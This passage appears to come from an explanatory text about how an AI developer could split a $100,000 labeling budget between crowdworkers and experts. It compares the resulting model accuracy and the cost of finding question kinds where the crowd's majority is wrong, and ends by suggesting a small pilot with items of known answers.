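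A mixed plan can do better than either group alone, especially if the developer knows where the crowd is likely to be wrong.

| Plan for $100,000 | Kinds the model gets right |
|---|---|
| Crowd only | 91.0% |
| Experts only | 97.3% |
| Crowd labels everything, experts check every kind | 98.1% |
| Experts label only the 90 misleading kinds, crowd labels the rest | 99.8% |

In the last plan, five expert labels on each misleading kind cost $9,000. The other $91,000 buys 100 crowd labels for each remaining kind. A developer might be able to plan this way if earlier tests had shown that crowdworkers do well on everyday requests but badly on questions about medicines.

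Without such knowledge, the developer has to search for the misleading kinds. The crowd's disagreement is little help, because its members split about 70 to 30 on the misleading kinds and 74 to 26 on the others. One expert label for each kind costs $20,000. These labels contradict the crowd's majority on roughly 76 of the misleading kinds, but also on about 137 of the others, where the expert is wrong. Five more expert labels on each disputed kind settle most of these cases for another $21,300. The search costs enough that a mixed plan loses much of its advantage and only slightly outperforms experts alone. AI annotators could make the search cheaper by doing the first check, provided they don't make the same mistakes as the crowd.

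The calculation treats every kind of question as equally important and assumes that the model learns each one separately. Real models generalize, so correct labels on one kind of question may fix mistakes on another, and wrong labels may cause them. One error about a dangerous dose may also matter more than a hundred errors about tone, which would justify paying more for experts on dosage questions alone. Before spending the full budget, a developer could have several crowdworkers and several experts label a few hundred items with known answers. This would show how often each group's majority is wrong, which the developer can't infer from the accuracy of individual labels.
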